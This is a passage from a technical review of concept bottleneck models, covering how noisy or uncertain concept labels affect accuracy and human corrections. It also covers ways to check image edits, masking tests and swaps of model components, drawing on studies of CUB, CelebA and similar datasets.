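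Correcting every concept removes g's scores from the calculation, so any remaining errors come from f. At 10% noise, f is almost unaffected, and most of the lost accuracy comes from g's scores. At 40% noise, f misclassifies nearly half the birds even with every concept corrected, a higher error rate than the clean model has with no corrections.

The joint model keeps much more of its species accuracy. At 40% noise, it still identifies the right species half the time even though its concept scores are barely better than random guessing, which suggests heavy leakage. Someone who looked only at species accuracy would choose this model and then try to correct its concept scores, which no longer track the concepts.

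Park and colleagues also gave some training photographs the wrong species. This did little harm, while concept noise alone did almost as much harm as both kinds together. They suggest that a linear f is too simple to memorise wrong species labels. The comparison doesn't show that one wrong species label matters less than one wrong concept label, because the same noise percentage produces many more wrong concept labels than wrong species labels. At 10% noise, 90% of the photographs still have the right species, but the average photograph has 11 wrong concept labels out of 112, and almost none has all 112 right.

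The damage to g was uneven across concepts. For a given species, about 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and at 40% noise the model predicted these correctly only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the affected concepts included all five with the largest weights in f. Park and colleagues suspect that the affected concepts are more ambiguous. A simpler explanation is that most of them are present in that species. CUB's concepts are absent from most birds, so a model that predicts "absent" when uncertain gets the absent concepts right and misses the present ones, which are also the ones f relies on.

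### Two remedies for random errors

Park and colleagues' remedy during training is sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary training looks for weights w that give a low error, L(w). This method looks for weights whose error stays low even after the worst small change, ε, to them:

minimise over w: max L(w + ε), for all ε no longer than ρ

It raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise, and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40% noise. It raised accuracy more, by 4.7 points, without added noise, so it seems to improve training in general rather than correct for bad labels specifically.

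Choosing which concepts to correct made a larger difference. The researchers started with the concepts whose scores were closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. At 20% noise and with ordinary training, correcting ten concepts in this order raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, compared with 62.1% for ten random concepts. At 40% noise, ten corrections in the same order raised accuracy only from 4.0% to 10.7%.

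This order could go wrong with the two waders. Their scores of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from 0.5, so the person might correct only the beak.

In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed how the model learns from each label. Ordinary training moves a score towards its label every time. In their method, CPO, the model makes a random yes/no guess based on its current score, and training moves the score only if the guess differs from the label. CPO therefore assumes only that the label is better than the guess, not that the label is right.

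If the model gives the labelled answer a probability of π, the ordinary update is proportional to 1 − π and the average CPO update to (1 − π)². At π = 0.5, these factors are 0.5 and 0.25. At π = 0.1, where the model rates the label as unlikely, they are 0.9 and 0.81, so CPO gives little protection if the label is wrong. Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort CPO's updates less than ordinary ones. However, halving every ordinary update would also satisfy the inequality they prove, so their experiments are better evidence than the proof.

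The researchers flipped labels with a probability of 0.1 to 0.4 on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA. Ordinary jointly trained bottleneck models lost considerable accuracy on CUB and CelebA, and corrections helped them less. With CPO, the models lost much less accuracy, and corrections remained effective until the flip probability reached 0.4. Even without added noise, CPO raised species accuracy on CUB from 75.3% to 80.0%.

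Another experiment altered labels within a group of related concepts, as when someone calls a red wing brown. These are the results for CUB:

| Chance of altering a group's label | Ordinary training: species accuracy, concept AUC | CPO: species accuracy, concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.3%, 0.937 | 80.0%, 0.952 |
| 0.1 | 74.1%, 0.914 | 79.6%, 0.941 |
| 0.2 | 71.9%, 0.851 | 79.3%, 0.893 |
| 0.3 | 68.1%, 0.757 | 78.4%, 0.804 |
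| 0.4 | 68.2%, 0.652 | 78.0%, 0.695 |

CPO loses only two points of species accuracy over this range, while its concept AUC falls from 0.952 to 0.695. At the highest noise level, it still identifies species better than the ordinary model does with clean labels, although its concept scores are far worse. CPO reduces the damage to the concepts, but the remaining damage is harder to notice because species accuracy stays high.

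### When the person isn't sure

In all these experiments, the simulated person knows the right value, except when the researchers enter wrong values on purpose. Park and colleagues also entered wrong values. A model trained on clean labels tolerated a few of them, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more accuracy.

Collins and colleagues studied what happens when real people are unsure about the corrections they give a model. They began with simulations, including one in which the model counted the ones among ten handwritten digits and some images blended a zero with a one. Models trained on labels that expressed no uncertainty performed poorly when given uncertain corrections. Training on uncertain labels helped, provided the labels weren't too uncertain.

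They then turned to CUB's certainty marks. A mark such as "probably" has to be turned into a number, and the choice of number sometimes changed the accuracy dramatically. It would also matter for the two waders. Suppose the person has set "curved beak" to 1 and marks the striped wing as "probably" present. Entering 0.95 for the wing gives species A a probability of 0.61, while entering 0.7 gives it 0.44 and changes the predicted species.

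CUB has one certainty mark for each group of options, so it is also unclear which options the worker doubted. Someone unsure about a beak may be unable to choose between "dagger" and "pointed" but certain that it isn't rounded. Spreading the doubt over every option can give absurd values. With 15 belly colours and "probably" set to 0.7, the chosen colour gets 0.7 and the other 14 get 0.3 each, as if the bird had about four extra belly colours. Collins and colleagues found that spreading doubt this widely made corrections substantially less useful.

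To avoid guessing what people meant, the researchers recruited 89 people online and asked them for probabilities directly. Each person judged all 28 groups of concepts for two birds, giving 4,984 annotations. For each group, people selected the plausible options and dragged a bar to set a probability for each. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, records who gave each answer, which the original CUB annotations don't. The images came from CUB's test set, and the researchers' models had consistently misclassified about half of them.

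The researchers then checked calibration, meaning whether attributes that a person rates at 80% are present 80% of the time. Most people were reasonably well calibrated, partly because they correctly gave many rare colours a probability of zero, but a few were very poorly calibrated. People tended to set low probabilities too low and high ones too high. Their answers clustered at 0, 100 and 50. The bars started at 50, so some of those answers may come from people who never moved the bar.

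These checks compared answers with the average CUB label for the species, which the researchers say is not definitive. If a bird's tail is hidden, 50% may be the most honest answer, but the check compares it with what is typical of the species. Doubt also varied between concepts. People were much more consistent in the total probability they assigned for eye colour than for upperpart colour, partly because a bird's upperparts can have several colours at once.

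Finally, Collins and colleagues used these answers to correct a concept embedding model. Some corrections changed the model's prediction from a wrong species to the right one, and others did the reverse. A poor choice of concept is unlikely to have caused the harmful examples, because they come from a simulation that knew the right species and each person's answers, and always chose the remaining correction that best supported that species.

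The paper gives examples of these reversals but not their rate. Because the researchers favoured difficult photographs, harm may be less common on ordinary ones. It's also unclear from the examples which reversals came from human mistakes and which from accurate answers that conflict with what the model learned, such as "no stripes" for a bird whose species is labelled "striped". Training on uncertain labels reduced the overall loss but didn't eliminate it.

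Later work has made models more robust, as with CPO, and has compared sources of corrections. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested perfect corrections, expert corrections and corrections by a language model on a synthetic task about robots. Corrections improved most models when the concepts were sound, but could reduce accuracy when the concept set was generated automatically. In one design, a correction replaces the concept's internal representation with a learned one for "present" or "absent". The benchmark showed that this does almost nothing if the model never learned to recognise the concept, because the two learned representations are then nearly identical.

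### How people's errors differ from random flips

Flipping labels at random gives every concept the same error rate. If two people each mislabel a share e of the images independently, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of them. By this formula, the disagreements that Wu and colleagues counted on CelebA imply an error rate of about 0.15% for "eyeglasses", 8% for "smiling" and 43% for "pointy nose", so an average rate describes none of these concepts well.

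Uniform flips also exaggerate the damage to rare concepts, because they produce errors that people don't make, such as labelling 10% of sparrows as having a hooked beak. If a concept appears in 5% of images and 10% of the labels flip, about two thirds of its "present" labels are wrong.

In another way, random flips are too mild, because they tend to cancel out across a species' photographs, unlike errors that most raters share, such as ignoring slight bends.

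Park and colleagues tried two less uniform kinds of noise, one within groups of related concepts and one among neighbouring concepts in the list. Both did about as much harm as independent flips. Penaloza and colleagues also flipped CUB labels more often when the worker had been less certain, and CPO still reached a higher species accuracy than ordinary training (79.3% against 73.3%). These tests make it less likely that the results depend on one pattern of flips, but a random process still produced all the errors.

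Another experiment by Park and colleagues shows how much the kind of error matters. They asked ChatGPT which concepts apply to each species. By their measure, its answers matched only 21.8% of the dataset's labels. This can't be a plain match rate, since random yes/no answers would match half. A model trained on ChatGPT's labels still reached 68.5%, a loss of only 5.8 points. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels caused a loss almost three times as large.

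This is probably because ChatGPT makes the same mistakes for every photograph of a species, so the labels still identify the species, as class-level labels do. A person correcting this model from a photograph would often contradict what it had learned.

Real disagreement between annotators can also lower accuracy more than random label flips do. Saralajew and colleagues' bottleneck model reached 58.2% accuracy when trained on CUB workers' own answers, 18% of which differ from the species-wide labels. Park and colleagues' joint model reached 69.2% with 20% of labels flipped at random, though the two studies used different networks.

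Some conclusions don't depend on where the labelling errors fall. Correcting a concept score can't repair f if f learned from bad labels. Class accuracy can be good even when the concept scores are poor, and replacing a score with a correct human judgement can make the prediction worse.

The sizes of the losses don't carry over to real labels, and neither does the advice to correct uncertain concepts first. If raters consistently apply a rule that the person making corrections would reject, the model can still produce a high-confidence score, and a search for uncertain scores will then miss the problem.

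### An experiment with recorded disagreement

To measure the effect of real disagreement, researchers could have eight people label ten concepts on 3,000 photographs of 50 bird species. Four more people would label only the 1,000 photographs kept for testing. The 280,000 answers would take about 230 hours at three seconds each. The researchers would then build four sets of training labels from the eight people's answers on the other 2,000 photographs.

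| Training labels | What they keep of the real disagreement |
|---|---|
| Majority answers, flipped at the average rate at which one person departs from the majority | Only its overall amount |
| Majority answers, flipped at each concept's own rate | Which concepts people dispute |
| The answer of a random person, drawn anew for every image and concept | Which images they dispute as well |
| One person's answers for a whole block of images | Each person's habits as well |

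They would train the same model on each set, several times from different starting points. On the test photographs, they would replace one concept score at a time with the recorded answer of one of the four new people. For each concept, they would count how many corrections change the predicted species from wrong to right and how many change it from right to wrong. Because the true species is known, they could tell whether a correction helped without deciding whose idea of "curved" is correct. Repeating the corrections with the original eight people's answers would show whether people correct a model better when it was trained on their own labels.

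If all four sets led to about the same number of harmful corrections, random flips would be an adequate substitute for real disagreement, at least for these concepts. If the number rose between the second and third sets, that would suggest the problem lies in particular photographs, such as those with hidden or borderline beaks, which need separate answers on the rating form. If it rose only with the fourth set, that would suggest the problem lies in the raters' habits. The researchers would then have to agree on a narrower definition, or train the model on labels from people who use the word as the model's future users do.

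## Checking that an edit changes the named concept and little else

Psychologists who try to make people anxious in an experiment usually also measure whether those people became anxious, which they call a manipulation check. The equivalent check for an edited bird photograph is to ask people whether they see the intended change, whether they see any other change, and whether the result still looks like a photograph. Without this check, a researcher who adds stripes to a wing and sees the classifier switch to "woodpecker" can't tell whether the stripes caused the switch.

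### Blind ratings of a striped wing

Suppose a researcher has 100 photographs of birds with plain wings and 100 of birds with striped wings. An image editor adds stripes to the first group and removes them from the second. It also makes a placebo version of each photograph by redrawing the wing with its original pattern.

For each of the 600 pictures, five people answer four questions: is the wing striped, is the bill long, is the body brown, and does the picture look altered? They see one picture at a time in random order, and nobody sees two versions of the same bird. They don't know which pictures the editor has changed or which concept the study is about. The researcher then compares the majority answers for each new version with those for the original.

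| Version | Wing label changed | Bill or body label changed | Looks altered | Passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes added | 84% | 22% | 10% | 59% |
| Stripes removed | 70% | 14% | 15% | 51% |
| Placebo | 2% | 6% | 5% | – |

The acceptance rate is 59% for adding stripes and 51% for removing them. The side-effect rates are 22% and 14%. The placebo versions also have a side-effect rate of 6%, partly because two groups of raters don't always agree about nearly identical pictures, so adding stripes accounts for about 16 of the 22 percentage points. The editor may have learned about stripes mainly from woodpeckers and changed the bill to match.

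Suppose the classifier's probability of "woodpecker" rises by an average of 20 percentage points over all 100 additions, 12 over the 59 accepted ones, and 3 in the placebo versions of those 59 birds. The best estimate for the stripes alone is then about 9 points (12 minus 3), and it applies only to birds that the editor handles well. If most of the rejected pictures show birds in flight, the researcher still doesn't know how stripes affect the classifier's output for flying birds.

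Testing both edits that add a concept and edits that remove it helps to detect traces left by the editor. If adding stripes and removing them both raise the predicted probability, the classifier is probably responding to something the editor leaves behind in both cases.

Questions to participants shouldn't reveal the purpose of the edit, because naming the change encourages people to see it. A user study for *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), for example, named the change: participants saw an original and an edited bird side by side and rated how likely it was that the edit reflected the intended change, such as beak colour. Side-by-side viewing is still useful afterwards, when a second group can describe any differences they notice. Their answers may reveal nuisance attributes the researcher hadn't thought to ask about.

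### How often edits of faces change something else

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied which features of a face cause gender classifiers to make mistakes. They used an image generator to produce 1,000 sets of eight faces that varied in skin tone, hair length and gender. Five people rated each face for each of seven attributes and for how fake it looked. Another 5,000 faces were rated to find the editing directions. The 520,000 ratings cost 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200 in total.

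The researchers used the raters' answers, not the generator's settings, as the true attributes. In one set, for example, raters saw a man where the settings specified a woman. The researchers also dropped faces that looked fake or that raters placed near the middle of the scale for skin tone, gender or hair length. This left 5,713 of the 8,000 faces, or 71%. This filter is more lenient than the test behind the acceptance rate above, because it could keep a face that gained a beard along with longer hair.

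This did happen to some of the men. Balakrishnan and colleagues show examples but don't report how often. Because raters had scored facial hair, the researchers could allow for it with a regression:

error = β₀ + β₁ × (hair length) + β₂ × (beard) + …

The coefficient β₁ estimates the effect of hair length with the other rated attributes held fixed. The researchers suspect that the added beards explain why the classifiers didn't make more errors on men with longer hair. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned dark-skinned men into dark-skinned women. They noticed the earrings only after they collected the ratings, so they couldn't adjust for them.

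In a later study, *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) collected nine ratings per attribute for generated faces. Ratings of age and expression followed the intended changes. The researchers also asked people whether two pictures showed the same person. This can reveal that an edit has produced someone else's face, a side effect that a list of attributes might miss.

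*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower acceptance rate for edits of real photographs. The study used a text-guided editor to change the apparent sex of people in two sets of face photographs, CelebA and LFW. Five annotators judged each pair of original and edited photographs, and a pair passed if at least three voted it "correct". Only 230 of 720 CelebA pairs (32%) and 144 of 632 LFW pairs (23%) passed. Each vote covered both whether the intended change was made and whether everything else stayed the same, so these figures don't show how many edits failed and how many had side effects.

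Five new annotators then checked the surviving pairs.

| | Sex changed correctly | Blond hair, grey hair and smile preserved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| LFW | 98.6% | 93.8% |

An average of 96.0% over three attributes means that between 4% and 12% of the CelebA pairs had an unwanted change in at least one attribute. For LFW, the range is 6% to 19%. These rates cover only these three attributes, which Jung and colleagues chose partly because others, such as "big nose", are subjective.

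Even rare side effects of an edit can affect the conclusion. An ordinary classifier for blond hair changed its answer on 10.3% of the CelebA pairs, and Jung and colleagues count every such change as unfair. But if the editor altered blond hair in 4% of the pairs, a perfect classifier would have changed its answer on those pairs. One classifier that Jung and colleagues trained to be fairer changed its answer on only 2.5%, which might be too few.

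The acceptance rate also depends on what counts as part of the concept. When the editor changed feminine features, it tended to remove make-up too. Jung and colleagues say make-up isn't a sex characteristic, but they allowed it to change so that they wouldn't reject pairs for that reason alone. A classifier that relies on lipstick could therefore appear to respond to sex.

### What automatic checks miss

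Comparing pixels before and after an edit is an easy way to find changes in the wrong place. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), the average difference across 480 pairs of pictures was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) makes this a rule, requiring enough change inside the concept's region and little outside. Neither comparison can detect an unintended smile that appears when an edit raises the cheekbones, because both changes are inside the face.

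When a concept can be measured, the researcher can calculate how much of the requested change an edit produced. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) compares two ways of enlarging the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, on MRI scans. One produced 82.1% of the requested change and the other 46.8%, but the weaker method preserved the rest of the anatomy better. Suppose a classifier's output rose by 8.2 points after the stronger edit and 4.7 after the weaker one. If the effect is proportional to the size of the edit, both results imply a rise of about 10 points for the full change. A researcher who ignored the size of the edits would think the two methods disagreed.

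Many studies use a classifier to judge whether an edit worked. By this test, the baseline method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) succeeded on 99.8% of face edits. But a face detector failed significantly more often on the baseline's images than on those from the paper's own method, which suggests that some of the baseline's images no longer looked like faces.

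### When the judge learned from the disputed labels

A classifier trained on the labels under test can also learn their faults. Suppose CelebA's labellers ticked "high cheekbones" mainly when a person was smiling. An editor adds a smile to 100 faces, and a classifier trained on CelebA detects high cheekbones in 95 of them. Blind raters see a new smile in 90 and higher cheekbones in only 30. The classifier would still do well on CelebA's test photographs, because those were labelled the same way. A second classifier trained on the same labels would probably make the same mistake.

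New raters with a fixed definition can expose this fault, but only if they agree with each other about the unedited faces. Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on "high cheekbones" no more often than they would by chance. When agreement is that low, nobody can show that an edit changed the concept.

Vision-language models don't have to learn the concept from CelebA's labels, but their ratings can be affected by things unrelated to the edit. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested five model judges on 1,196 edited images. They added cues that shouldn't affect the quality of the edit, such as a small sticker or a false statement that most evaluators had liked the edit. The false statement raised every judge's ratings. The sticker changed Kimi K2.5's ratings by about 1 point on a ten-point scale, compared with about 0.3 points in a control without a cue. Gemini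 3.5's ratings changed by at least 1.5 points even in the control.

The judges also chose between two edits of the same picture. Swapping the order of the edits reversed up to 60.9% of their choices, whereas repeating the same question reversed 1.0% to 10.5%. A researcher who uses a model judge should therefore include placebo edits, try both orders and avoid hinting at the desired answer in the prompt.

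Huang and colleagues also had to confirm that their cues left the edits intact. They tested their checking models on some images in which they had deliberately blurred or partly undone the edit. In one of their two sets of human checks, annotators didn't know which cue they were looking at until they had finished. Adding deliberately flawed images would also improve the striped-wing study. If raters miss a bill that the researcher has lengthened on purpose, the low rate of side effects they report is weak evidence that the edits had few.

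### Editing the model

Some interventions change the model instead of the picture. *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules* (Santurkar et al., 2021) presents a way to alter a classifier's weights so that the classifier treats one concept like another, such as snow under a vehicle like ordinary road. Raters can't judge the weights, but they can label the test photographs without seeing the classifier's predictions.

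Suppose the classifier misidentified the vehicle in 200 wintry photographs. Raters call the ground fresh snow in 150 of them and slush in 50. The edit corrects 135 of the first group and 5 of the second. Its success rate is 90% if "snow" means only fresh snow, but 70% if it includes slush. An automatic snow detector trained only on fresh snow would leave out the slush and give the 90% figure.

To measure side effects, the researcher counts the predictions on photographs without snow that were correct before the edit and wrong after it, especially on photographs with white sand or fog. A weight change of the same size in a random direction can serve as the control.

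How well a concept has been removed from an image generator also depends on how the concept is defined. Suppose that before the removal, raters see a beard in 92 of 100 pictures generated from "a man with a beard". After it, they see full beards in 4 of 100 and stubble in another 30. Either 4% or 34% of the pictures still show the concept, depending on whether stubble counts. The same question may explain why CelebA's original labellers disagreed with the people who audited its "no beard" label.

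The choice of judge matters here too, as it did in *DifFRACT*, where the human annotator accepted far more of the reflection removals than the model did.

The raters should also judge whether the pictures still show men of about the same age. An edit that removes beards by making the generator draw women has failed. Some prompts should describe a bearded man without using the word "beard", because the edit may have changed only the response to that word. Given the same prompt, the edited generator may produce an entirely different picture, so the researcher should compare rates over many pictures. Pictures from the original generator with new random starting points show how much those rates vary without any edit.

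### Hiding the part that carries the concept

Masking tests check whether a concept score depends on the right part of an image. The researcher hides the wing and compares the drop in the "striped wing" score with the drop after hiding another part. If hiding the wing lowers the score by 0.30 and hiding the belly lowers it by 0.25, only 0.05 of the drop is specific to the wing.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this on CUB and on COCO, a set of everyday scenes in which each concept is an object such as a bowl. For an image x and a concept j, they calculate

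change = |score of j with a part hidden − score of j with nothing hidden|

They average this once with the concept's own part hidden and once with an unrelated, non-overlapping part hidden. The table includes two standard concept bottleneck models and several variants. The probabilistic model represents each concept as a range of possible values, and the label-free model learns its concepts without human labels.

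| Dataset and model | Own part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO, standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, which part the researchers hid made almost no difference. In one example, the model still predicted the tail colour after they covered the tail. The blurring tests in Saralajew and colleagues' audit of CUB point to the same problem.

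The averages may understate the effect, because most CUB concepts are absent from any one bird and hiding a part can't lower a score that is already near zero. Raman and colleagues looked separately at confident predictions about tail colour and shape. Larger masks changed these predictions more, but even a mask with a radius of 30% of the image width didn't change them much.

Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding and probabilistic models where possible, partly because these did better on some of their tests. The CUB results don't support this advice. Those models' scores barely change whichever part of the bird is hidden, so the scores aren't evidence that a model uses the tail, for example, when it predicts a tail concept.

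Their other two measures don't need masks:

- *Locality leakage* searches for the change outside the concept's region that moves its score the most. The researchers used computer-generated images of triangles and squares, in which the shape in one position gives no information about the shape in another. The score could still change by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search can produce patterns that would never occur in a photograph, so this shows what can influence a score, but not what usually does.
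- *Locality intervention* compares images that have the same label for a concept and takes the largest difference in their scores. On CUB and COCO, this fell to 0.14 when the training set included half of the available concept combinations. The measure relies on the labels to show that the concept hasn't changed. If one of two birds with the label "striped wing" actually has a plain wing, a model that scores both correctly will appear to fail.

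### Does the mask itself change the score?

The main objection to masking is that a picture with a hole or a blurred patch looks unlike any of the model's training images. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) blur regions of a photograph to find which ones support an internal feature. If blurring a region switches the feature off, they treat that region as evidence for the feature. They acknowledge that the blur may have switched the feature off by making the picture unusual, and they call the problem unsolved.

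Control masks only partly correct for the effect of making the picture unusual. If both masks have this effect equally, the gap of 0.049 between them for the standard COCO model still reflects the missing object. But the effects may differ if one masked part is larger, or if a hole in a bird's head disrupts the model more than a hole in its tail. The control mask should therefore be the same size as the original and about as close to the centre of the bird.

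Researchers can also change what fills the mask. Raman and colleagues repeated the CUB test with average pixel values instead of black and found the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the colour black caused the result, though both fills leave an unnatural patch.

The objection is more serious when a score falls than when the choice of mask makes no difference. The mask could explain the near-equal CUB results only if hiding unrelated parts disrupted the scores almost exactly as much as removing the evidence in the right part does. That could happen for one concept, but it is less likely to explain the same pattern in four kinds of model.

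Replacing the striped wing with a plain one leaves no hole in the picture. Blinded raters can then check that the stripes are gone and the rest of the bird looks the same. If the "striped wing" score stays high on pictures that pass this check, the model must be using something other than the stripes.

### Swapping parts between models

A model might also encode information in its concept scores that only its own class predictor can use. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) tests for this by training several models separately, then combining the concept predictor g from one with the class predictor f from another. If both models use the scores in the same way, accuracy should barely change.

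On computer-generated shapes with five classes, the swapped models were 100% accurate when the concept labels had full weight in training. With a hundredth of that weight, the original models still averaged 99.6% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 20.5% after a swap, about the same as guessing. The concept scores matched the true labels only 51.6% of the time, so the models had predicted the right classes without learning the named concepts.

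On CUB, with the concept labels at full weight, average accuracy fell only from 70.7% to 70.2% after swapping components between models. This is good evidence against a private code in these models, but it doesn't show that their scores depend on the right parts of the bird. All five models learned from the same species-wide labels. If each one predicts a bird's tail from its head, swapping their components can still leave accuracy unchanged.

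Averages can also hide disagreements between models about individual photographs. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five models gave "grey legs" scores of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Such photographs are worth showing to several people. If they agree about the legs, the models need improving. If they disagree, the problem may be in the definition or the photograph.

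A researcher could apply the swap test to the labels by training some models on labels from crowdworkers and others on labels from ornithologists, using the same photographs. If accuracy falls by 1 point after a swap within either group of models but by 12 points after a swap between groups, the difference in labels has led the models to use the concept scores differently. The researcher should then look at the photographs that the crowdworkers and ornithologists labelled differently, to find out whether they disagree about what the concept means or only about how pronounced a feature must be for the label to apply.
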